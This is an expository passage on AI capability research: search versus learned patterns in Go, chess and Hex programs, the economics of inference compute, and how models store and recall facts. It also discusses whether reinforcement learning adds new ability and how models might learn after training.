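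The correlation is weaker evidence about search than it seems. If slow thinking improved every player by the same amount, blitz results would predict ordinary results perfectly, however large the improvement. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) also objects that blitz players still have time to calculate and that stronger players do so more accurately.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, came closer to a direct comparison. They found that Garry Kasparov played only slightly below his usual rating when he faced about six grandmasters at once, with far less time for each move. But van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, point out that he lost about 100 rating points, enough to drop him from first in the world to about tenth. In their own data, from an online chess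 server and world championship matches, differences in skill predicted results less well as games got faster. They concluded that strong players depend on slow thinking at least as much as weak players do. However, fast games may contain more random blunders, which would also weaken the prediction.

None of these studies could switch off a player's search completely. A computer program makes that possible.

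### How a Go program combines patterns with search

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) called arguably the strongest Go player in history, learned the game from its rules alone by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a system that combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network immediately gives each move a probability of being the best choice and estimates the current player's chance of winning. The search then uses the network to explore what might happen next.

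The search runs many simulations, each of which starts from the current position and follows one line of play. At every step, it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of:

$$Q(a) + c\,\frac{P(a)}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the network's original probability for the move, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $Q(a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions reached through it. The factor $c$ controls how much the search explores. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages and counts for the moves that led there. After many simulations, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

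Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.3. The search has tried A five times, with an average winning chance of 0.45, and B twice, with an average of 0.55. With $c$ = 1, A scores 0.45 + 0.6/6 = 0.55 and B scores 0.55 + 0.3/3 = 0.65, so the next simulation tries B. If B continues to do well, the program will play it, even though the network gave A the higher probability.

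Silver and colleagues also tested the network without search by having it play the move it gave the highest probability. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, this test measures the program's crystallised intelligence, and the improvement from searching is its fluid intelligence.

### What search adds when the weights stay the same

Strength in these experiments is measured in Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If player A is rated $d$ points above player B, A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is:

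$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points on the Elo scale means winning about three games in four. Silver and colleagues report a rating of 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's network alone and 5,185 for the full program with five seconds per move. Search therefore added 2,130 points. Under the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

Search's gain of 2,130 Elo points is a real measurement, but it can't be used to split the program's strength into percentages for knowledge and thinking. Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Dividing 2,130 by the program's rating of 5,185 gives search a 41% share, but adding 5,000 points to every player's rating would reduce that share to 21% without changing any of the predictions.

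The network alone was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 graphics chips. It had learned better patterns, which made up for nearly all the benefit of the older program's search. But those patterns came partly from earlier thinking, because AlphaGo Zero searched before every move during training, and its developers adjusted the network to predict the results. The larger version trained this way for 40 days, over 29 million games.

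Silver and colleagues also varied the network while keeping the time per move fixed at five seconds. They trained four network designs on the same games and combined each with the same search. Two design changes each added about 600 points. Some of this gain came from faster computation, but most seems to have come from better evaluations.

Chess programs show a similar pattern. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of two programs with and without search. Each program has a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which evaluates positions.

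| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added 478 points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's. Without search, Leela's value network came within 52 points of AlphaZero with search. The gains from search can't be compared with the 2,130-point gain in Go, because the games, opponents and amounts of search were different.

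### How far a program can get without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to play chess without search. They took the positions from 10 million online games and used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained networks, of the same kind that language models use, to predict these 15 billion estimates. To play, the largest network evaluates each legal move once and chooses the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

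Ruoss and colleagues' chess model reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people online, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only about 1% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so it can't have memorized most of the answers. But its rating against other programs was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings from the two groups of players aren't comparable, and that programs may exploit the model's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively than people do.

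The network also had trouble finishing won games. If one move forces checkmate in three moves and another in five, both have a winning chance of 100%, so the network may switch between plans without carrying out either. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them looked certain to win, so the rating of 2,895 includes a little help from search.

A network can still capture, in a single pass, facts about a position that seem to require looking far ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) shows a position where the losing side can save itself with a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can never break. The network found the only drawing move and evaluated the position as a draw. A search might need to examine a very long series of moves to establish that the attack cannot succeed.

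A network that plays without search still computes in steps, one for each layer. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a smaller version of their network while holding the number of weights constant. It solved 55% of puzzles with two layers and 81% with 16, but going to 32 layers brought no further gain (80%).

### The price of training in units of thinking

If a developer can strengthen a program either by training it more or by letting it think longer, some amount of extra thinking should make up for a given reduction in training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this trade-off for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method, saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training, and varied how many positions some of these versions could examine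 before moving.

On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much computation in training replaced about fifteen times as much thinking during play. A player that needs to examine 512 positions per move could do equally well with about 34 after ten times as much training, and with two or three after a hundred times as much. No further reduction is possible once the player examines only one position per move.

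Each version's strength rose with thinking time along an S-shaped curve and eventually levelled off, so more search couldn't turn every weak version into a strong one.

Jones was surprised that a little computation used for thinking could replace much more used for training. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. But the system has to do this thinking again in every game, whereas it only has to be trained once.

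In an invented example with the same exchange rate, a model costs $1 million to train and $1.50 in thinking per answer. Spending $10 million on training instead cuts the thinking cost to $0.10 per answer. The extra $9 million saves $1.40 per answer, so it pays for itself after about 6.4 million answers. The extra training would therefore save money for a company with a billion questions, but not for one with a thousand.

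### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, lists several ways language models can use extra thinking compute: longer deliberation, multiple samples, search over partial solutions, checking and reranking. Reasoning models use longer deliberation. In repeated sampling, a model attempts the same problem many times, and the attempts differ because each token is chosen partly at random.

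If each attempt has a probability $p$ of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. But the user needs to know which attempt is right. For a programming task, a computer can run tests on each attempt. For a historical question there may be no such check, and the system might return the most common answer instead.

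Voting can make the result worse. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40%, a majority vote over 11 attempts is right about 75% of the time, and one over 101 attempts about 98%. If the model is right only 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, those figures drop to about 25% and 2%.

On a test with 70 questions of the first kind and 30 of the second, the average score is 54 with one attempt per question, about 60 with 11 attempts, and about 69 with 101. This method can never raise the score above 70, because on the other 30 questions the extra computation only makes the model more reliably wrong. The total score doesn't show this, because it keeps rising.

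Longer reasoning can have a similar weakness, because an early mistake can lead the model away from an answer it would otherwise have given immediately. A language model usually has no fixed rules for checking its steps or its final answer, as a chess program does for checking moves and results.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was released in 2024. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that a hundred times as much thinking compute raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, from around 20% to around 80%. That is an average of about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Another tenfold increase could not have added as much, because the score cannot exceed 100%.

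A comparison from 2025 shows how much the model itself matters. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini with high reasoning effort needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 with low reasoning effort reached the same score with about 5 million tokens, roughly a ninth as many. Comparing only the scores would miss this improvement. The result resembles the exchange in Hex, although the two models differ in many ways and GPT-5.2 may do more computation for each token.

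Developers can also shorten a model's reasoning directly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning length is therefore a poor measure of how well a model thinks.

### How much recent progress came from longer thinking

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that much recent progress depends on expensive thinking. His argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. According to Epoch AI's summary, Ord thinks this training helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. The developer must pay for those outputs every time someone uses the model.

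Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning itself gives poor returns. In OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundred times as much of this training raised the AIME score only from around 33% to around 66%. He takes this to be about half as steep as the gain from thinking, so matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking would require 10,000 times as much training. He found later OpenAI models broadly consistent with this.

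The 10,000 is a rough figure because it treats 33 points as half of 60. The exact ratio gives about 4,300. Epoch AI points out that the chart has few data points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that better training methods can change the slope. In one study, at a much smaller scale, a newer method gave more than twice the slope of an older one. If the slope for o1 doubled, the 10,000 would fall to 100, and training would give the same return as thinking.

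Epoch AI accepts that longer outputs account for much of the benefit of reinforcement learning, and that thinking is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already sometimes solve. It disagrees mainly about how long the cost stays high. In the FrontierMath comparison, the cost of a 27% score fell about threefold in eight months, even though GPT-5.2 cost more per token. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years.

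That trend may make the newer models look more capable than they are. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one's reasoning, and Epoch AI notes that such models do especially well on benchmarks but tend to fail more easily elsewhere. It also expects that models below some minimum size can't be generally capable.

The two sides are partly measuring different things, so both can be right. Ord looks at what the best models cost when they come out, and Epoch AI at what the same capability costs later. If each year's most advanced task costs $50,000 at first and $5,000 a year later, old capabilities keep getting cheaper while customers who want the newest ones still pay $50,000. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen very fast, but that much of the progress in top scores came from more expensive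 models. Epoch AI likewise expects, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, that access to the best models may become more expensive while smaller ones quickly catch up.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that higher inference costs don't always mean more thinking about the same problem. If a model once used 10,000 tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and its successor uses 100,000 for a ten-hour task, the successor can finish larger tasks, but the amount of thinking per hour of human work hasn't changed. It argues that most of the recent progress probably didn't come from an unsustainable rise in thinking compute.

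To settle how much of recent progress came from thinking, researchers would need to test old and new models on the same tasks with the same thinking budget, then vary the budget for each. Epoch AI cites evidence that models' ability to reason without writing intermediate steps seems to be growing exponentially, and that reinforcement learning doesn't appear to be the cause. If that is right, part of recent progress is in what models can do without writing out steps, which longer outputs can't explain.

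### Whether speed or copies can replace quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways for a system to far exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. In terms of the four ingredients, speed and collective superintelligence come mainly from processing capacity, while quality superintelligence needs better learned patterns or better use of knowledge.

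The Hex results show that speed can make up for quality within limits. A less trained player can match a better one by examining fifteen times as many positions for every tenfold gap in training, until its performance levels off. De Groot's comparison suggests that people have such limits too, since the amateur still understood less than Euwe when given 180 times as long. In Go, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 using four specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

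Copies also have to share the work well. Ruoss and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish that used about the same total time. One searched each legal move separately for 50 milliseconds, like thirty analysts who each study one move without sharing what they find. The other ran a single search of the whole position for 1.5 seconds, and its rating was 224 points higher. The single search could probably abandon bad moves early and spend the time on good ones, though part of the gap may come from how the divided version chose between equally winning moves.

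Jones describes a simple model that fits his results and suggests why copies can help. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time, which is close to what he found in Hex. With ten times as many, it wins ten games in eleven. The model assumes that a player always recognises its best number and every player draws from the same range.

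Both assumptions matter for AI systems. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once. If each copy independently had a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, 100 million copies would almost certainly produce about a hundred correct solutions. For a mathematical proof that a computer can check, this might be as good as having a much better mathematician. For a medical diagnosis without a decisive test, it would be hard to pick out the correct answers from nearly 100 million wrong ones. Copies with the same weights also tend to make the same mistakes, so if the model's training gives it no way to reach the right idea, running more copies wouldn't help.

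## Experiments that separate having knowledge from using it

Longer thinking, a better prompt, and training that makes stored facts easier to retrieve can each raise a model's score without adding knowledge to its weights. A new model may therefore answer more factual questions correctly than the old one because it uses its knowledge better, not because it has more.

Linguists and psychologists distinguish what someone knows (competence) from what they do when they have to show it (performance). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the right form, so this is only a failure of performance. If the same person can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, they lack competence in that language.

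A badly chosen test can hide competence. Babies may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, even if they know that things fall. When psychologists showed babies puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they expected the objects to fall. A fairer test can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak English, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

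Firestone argues that comparisons of people and machines need the same care. An image-recognition program often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can describe a strange picture in any words. The person should have to choose from the same list before anyone concludes that the two see the picture differently. Firestone also recommends giving machines human limits or adapting the task to each.

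### Facts a model could recite but not use

Researchers can control what a language model is trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, each containing one fact. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on 2 October 1996, grew up in Princeton, and studied communications at MIT before working for Meta in Menlo Park. Allen-Zhu and Li then taught the models how to answer questions by training them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested the models on the other half.

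A model trained on one biography per person memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because the birth date always came straight after the name. A network more than five times as large also failed, even after training on the biographies 1,350 times. More varied training text did help.

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Correct answers |
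|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 41% |
| Five, in the same words but different orders | 70% |
| Five, in different words and orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from the numbers inside the network. In the model trained on single biographies, the probe could rarely identify a person's employer until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently linked Meta to a certain combination of birth date, university and degree rather than to Anya's name, so a question that mentions only her name doesn't give it enough information to answer. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe could find all six facts as soon as the name had appeared.

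Whether the first model "had" the fact depends on the test. It could complete Anya's biography, so it differed from a model that had never read about her. But training on varied text changed how the network stored the fact, so the gain didn't come only from better access to it.

These models were tiny by current standards. Ordinary training text also describes famous people in many different ways, so the problem should mainly affect facts that appear only once or twice. Varied descriptions of other people may help even with those facts, because rewriting the biographies of some of the invented people also raised accuracy for the others.

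### Facts that work in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that learns a fact in one direction can use it in the other. They trained GPT-3 further on 30 facts about invented people, each worded 30 ways but always with the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked who matched a description, but was right 0.1% of the time when asked what a named person had done. The many wordings didn't help with the second kind of question because none put the name first.

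GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named 79% of them correctly. They then asked for the child of each parent in the 1,573 pairs it had answered correctly, and it succeeded in 33% of cases. These percentages understate the gap, because the 33% covers only parents that GPT-4 had already named and counts a success if at least one of ten attempts was right.

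Berglund and colleagues could not see GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing personal information. But older models without that kind of training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

Models can easily reverse a statement when it is in the context window, so the failure isn't one of logic. A model also shouldn't reverse everything it reads. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement doesn't always give a valid one. For example, "Lisbon is a city" is true, but it doesn't follow that a city is Lisbon.

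One early remedy was to train models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that models trained this way did far better on reversed questions with the same amount of computation.

Recent models have much less trouble recalling facts in reverse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. When GPT-5 had to answer immediately, it recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it could think first, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

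In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the link in both directions but can't always recall it. Another possible explanation is that multiple-choice questions can be answered using only the forward link. If the source text names Oasis first, the question "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" reverses that order. But when Oasis is among the options, a model can start from the name and check whether the fact fits.

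Reasoning models seem to do something like this without being given options. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes a model, trained to reason, that proposes a name, recalls the description that goes with it and compares that description with the question. This takes longer than recalling the name directly and works only if the model recognises a correct match. It improved the model's answers to reversed questions, but the model still did worse than one with the fact in its context window, partly because models are unreliable at checking their own facts.

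### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

A network's internal states may contain information that never appears in its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues measured this in *Inside-Out* (2025), using three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and collected 1,000 answers to each question from each model. If the correct answer from their data set wasn't among these, they added it.

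They then ranked the answers in two main ways. The external rankings used only the probabilities a model gives to its words, either when it produces an answer or when someone asks it whether the answer is true. The internal ranking used a probe, which they had trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones by the network's internal states. The score for a ranking is the share of correct comparisons:

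$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer ranks above the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Google's Gemma 2 model confused the bus with BMW's B58 engine.

| Candidate answer | Correct | Probability that the model gives this answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
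| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | almost 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | almost 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | almost 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. "Volvo" has a higher probability than three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" has a higher probability than none, so $K$ is 3/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, so its $K$ is 8/8.

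Averaged over all three models, the internal score was 40% higher than the best external one. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama 3. These are relative figures, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

The probe's training questions were about different facts, so it can't simply have learned the answers. But for questions the model never answered correctly, the right answer came from the data set and all the wrong ones came from the model, so the probe might have picked out the right answer by detecting some difference between the two sources rather than by using the model's knowledge.

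Choosing the answer the probe scored highest raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the list had always included the correct answer, so the main obstacle was that the models never generated many of the correct answers the probe would have ranked first. All three models are now more than two years old, and the method takes too much computation to apply easily to much larger ones.

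### Missing facts or failed recall

Calderon and colleagues asked how many errors in newer models come from facts that were never stored ("empty shelves") and how many from facts the model can't reach ("lost keys"). Outsiders can't look inside most commercial models, so the researchers used behaviour to tell the two apart. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original article up to the point just before the fact. If the model could, without thinking first, complete the sentence or answer a question placed there, they counted the fact as stored. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction, without the article.

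GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without thinking, and 11% or 12% with thinking.

Making a model larger mostly helped it store facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were missing fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion. But the share that models stored and couldn't recall grew with size, to as much as 40% when they answered without thinking first. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of facts from popular ones, but it recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. That fits the biography experiment, since rare facts probably appear in fewer wordings.

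Part of the gap, however, arises because the two standards are unequal. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test and the results are independent. It would appear to have stored 99% of the facts but to know only 66%, although the tests are equally hard. Real results for the same fact are far from independent, so the true effect must be smaller. The article may also contain clues that help a model work out a fact it hasn't stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to remove facts that were easy to guess.

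Their stronger evidence is that thinking helped mainly with stored facts. In models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of facts that were stored but not immediately available, but only 5% to 20% of facts that were not stored. If thinking worked mostly by deduction or lucky guesses, the two rates should be closer.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a different test, in which researchers give the model the beginning of the correct answer. Of the errors that this hint can fix, more depend on the first token than on any later one. This is consistent with the model knowing the answer but failing to recall it. But a hint also makes the answer easier to guess, so some of the fixed errors may have been gaps in knowledge.

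The Wikipedia result probably doesn't extend to everything people ask about. Developers value Wikipedia as training text, and models may have stored far less about a small firm's history or last month's council meeting.

### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Recalling when someone joined a hall of fame doesn't require a chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help with such questions. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated this on two sets of questions, using three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. Reasoning improved the results for every model on both sets, and questions that required several steps didn't benefit noticeably more than simple ones.

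In one experiment, researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. On 1,000 difficult factual questions, this raised accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. On another 1,000 questions, built from simple templates, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the improvement came at least partly from the extra computation that more tokens allow. On the harder set, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined. Real reasoning improved accuracy more than any amount of filler did.

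The rest of the benefit comes from the content of the reasoning. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name when it had to answer immediately. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. Gekhman and colleagues then switched reasoning off and gave the model the facts it had recalled, leaving out any statement that revealed the answer. The model was right again, but filler of the same length didn't help. Across the question sets, a short list of recalled facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

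This method can also lead a model to a wrong answer, because the model may invent the intermediate facts it relies on. On the harder questions, 41.4% of the answers were right when all the recalled facts were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. A difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, so the gap isn't only due to hard questions, which tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers.

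In terms of the four ingredients, processing capacity improved the use of knowledge while learned patterns stayed the same.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has greatly improved scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. They often study this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over problems.

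Researchers usually estimate pass@$k$ by collecting more than $k$ attempts and calculating how often a random $k$ of them would include a correct one. If a model makes ten attempts and two are right, there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten. Of these, 56 contain no right answer, so pass@3 for that problem is 64/120, or about 53%.

Suppose a test has 100 problems. Before reinforcement learning, the base model solves each of 80 problems in 5% of attempts and never solves the other 20. After training, it solves each of 60 problems in 90% of attempts and never solves the other 40.

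| Attempts per problem | Base model: problems solved at least once | Trained model: problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 54 |
| 10 | 32 | 60 |
| 100 | 80 | 60 |

The trained model looks more than 13 times as good as the base model when each gets one attempt at a problem, but the base model does better when each gets 100. This is because training made the model reliable on some problems but unable to solve others it could solve before.

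In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models caught up with models trained by reinforcement learning when given many attempts, and that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training continued. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Six common training methods gave similar results, but distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another model, added new ways of reasoning.

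When a system catches up with a better one after many attempts, this is weaker evidence of ability if lucky guesses are possible. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a system that guesses at random has about a 63% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Lucky guesses are much less likely to succeed on programming problems with thorough tests, or on mathematics problems where someone checks the reasoning as well as the answer.

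*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model if the training follows a curriculum, which usually means starting with easier tasks and moving on to harder ones. That wouldn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who concluded that current methods had not achieved this but left open whether better ones could.

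To show that training created a new ability, researchers need problems that the base model fails on every attempt and the trained model solves regularly. Even then, no finite number of failures proves that the base model had no chance. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average will still fail 1,000 times in a row about 90% of the time. The 2025 study of hidden knowledge shows a further difficulty, since the right answer can be missing from 1,000 attempts and still rank first when answers are scored using the network's internal states.

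For long solutions, the dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A base model that gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time will complete the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete the proof 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but anyone who needs the whole proof would reasonably call this a new ability.

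The evidence that training improves access to existing knowledge is clearer for simple facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make a model reliably recall facts it previously produced only rarely, without adding new ones. The model must already give the right answer occasionally, because otherwise the training has nothing to reward. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning can improve recall, and that current reasoning models don't use their best method for it unless asked to think step by step.

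Reasoning seems to do more than increase the chance of answers that were already likely. Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. The models did better with reasoning on, even after 100 attempts, and in some cases nearly doubled the number of questions they answered correctly at least once. Yue and colleagues instead compared models before and after training, so the two results can both be right.

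### What has to match before crediting knowledge

Suppose a company reports that its old model answered 60% of a set of factual questions correctly and its new one answered 75%. If the old model answered immediately and the new one reasoned first, the old model might also reach 75% with reasoning on. If the new model could search the web, its score shows little about what is in its weights. The number of attempts matters just as much. GPT-4 scored 33% on reversed questions with ten tries, which isn't comparable to another model's score from one try. The company would have to give both models the same tools, amount of reasoning and number of attempts before crediting the new one with more knowledge.

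Both models should also get the same prompt, but identical wording isn't always fair. Berglund and colleagues note that slight changes to their prompt could raise accuracy, and a prompt that a developer refined for one model may work badly for another. It is better to report two comparisons, one with the same prompt for both models and one with the best known prompt for each. If the new model leads only when the prompt is the same, the old one may already have had the knowledge.

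A lead that remains after both comparisons can still come from better recall. To check, the company could give both models the original passages and have them fill in the missing facts without thinking. If the old model fills in as many as the new one, the new model has probably become better at recalling facts that both had stored.

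## Experiments on learning from new experience

A model's training ends before anyone uses it, so on its own it cannot recall the firm that started using it last week or a game that someone invented this morning. It can still learn about them from examples in its context window, from notes its harness keeps, or through changes to its weights.

### Three ways to learn after training

A model can learn from examples in its context window without any change to its weights. A bookkeeper pastes in five invoices with the correct account codes, and the model works out the pattern and codes the sixth. The examples affect the answer because the network computes each new token from everything in the window. But the model loses what it learned when the window empties, so every session that needs the examples has to include them again, and longer windows take more computation. Even a window of a million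 tokens holds only about as much text as a person can read in 40 hours, so a year of office work would not fit.

Notes last longer and take up less room, since a lesson condensed into a sentence adds only a few dozen tokens to a later session. However, the model may never write down what matters, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Game of 24 puzzles, or it may write down something false and then rely on it. For example, if an assistant sees a supplier bill twice for one delivery and notes that this supplier always does so, it may reject correct invoices for months.

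Changing the weights means training the model further on the new examples. The lesson then takes up no space in the context window, and the model can learn skills that nobody could put into words. But training takes more computation than writing a note, and a mistake is harder to remove from billions of weights than from a file. Typically, when this method fails, the model loses old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that add one, then on sums that add two, and found that it lost the first set as it learned the second.

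A network with only two weights shows how this happens. It multiplies one input by weight $a$ and another by weight $b$, then adds the results. Inputs of 1 and 1 should give 2, and the weights $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ achieve this. The developer then trains it on a new example, in which inputs of 1 and 0 should give 3. Training raises $a$ to 3 and leaves $b$ unchanged, because $b$ has no effect when its input is 0. The network now gets the new example right, but the old inputs give 4. It could have fit both examples with $a = 3$ and $b = -1$, and training on the two together would have led to those weights.

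Developers therefore mix old examples in with the new ones, which requires keeping the old data and training on it again. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and think that a robust system should keep acquiring and retaining knowledge. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories in 2025, which reflected the same limitation.

### Whether experience will matter more than text

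In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that learning from a system's own activity will come to matter far more than learning from human text. High-quality text is running out, and it contains only what people already know, so a system that imitates it is unlikely to surpass people by much. Experience doesn't have these limits, because as a system improves, it attempts harder tasks and produces harder material to learn from.

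Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated 100 million more by attempting proofs and having a computer check them. Silver and Sutton want future systems to learn in one long stream of activity instead of short, separate conversations, and to learn from measured results, such as a language student's exam marks, instead of a person's opinion of each answer.

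AlphaProof had unusually good conditions, though, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly and with certainty. A firm may wait a year to find out whether a marketing plan worked. AlphaProof also gained most of this experience in training, so its success shows that experience is good training material, but not that a model needs to change its weights after release.

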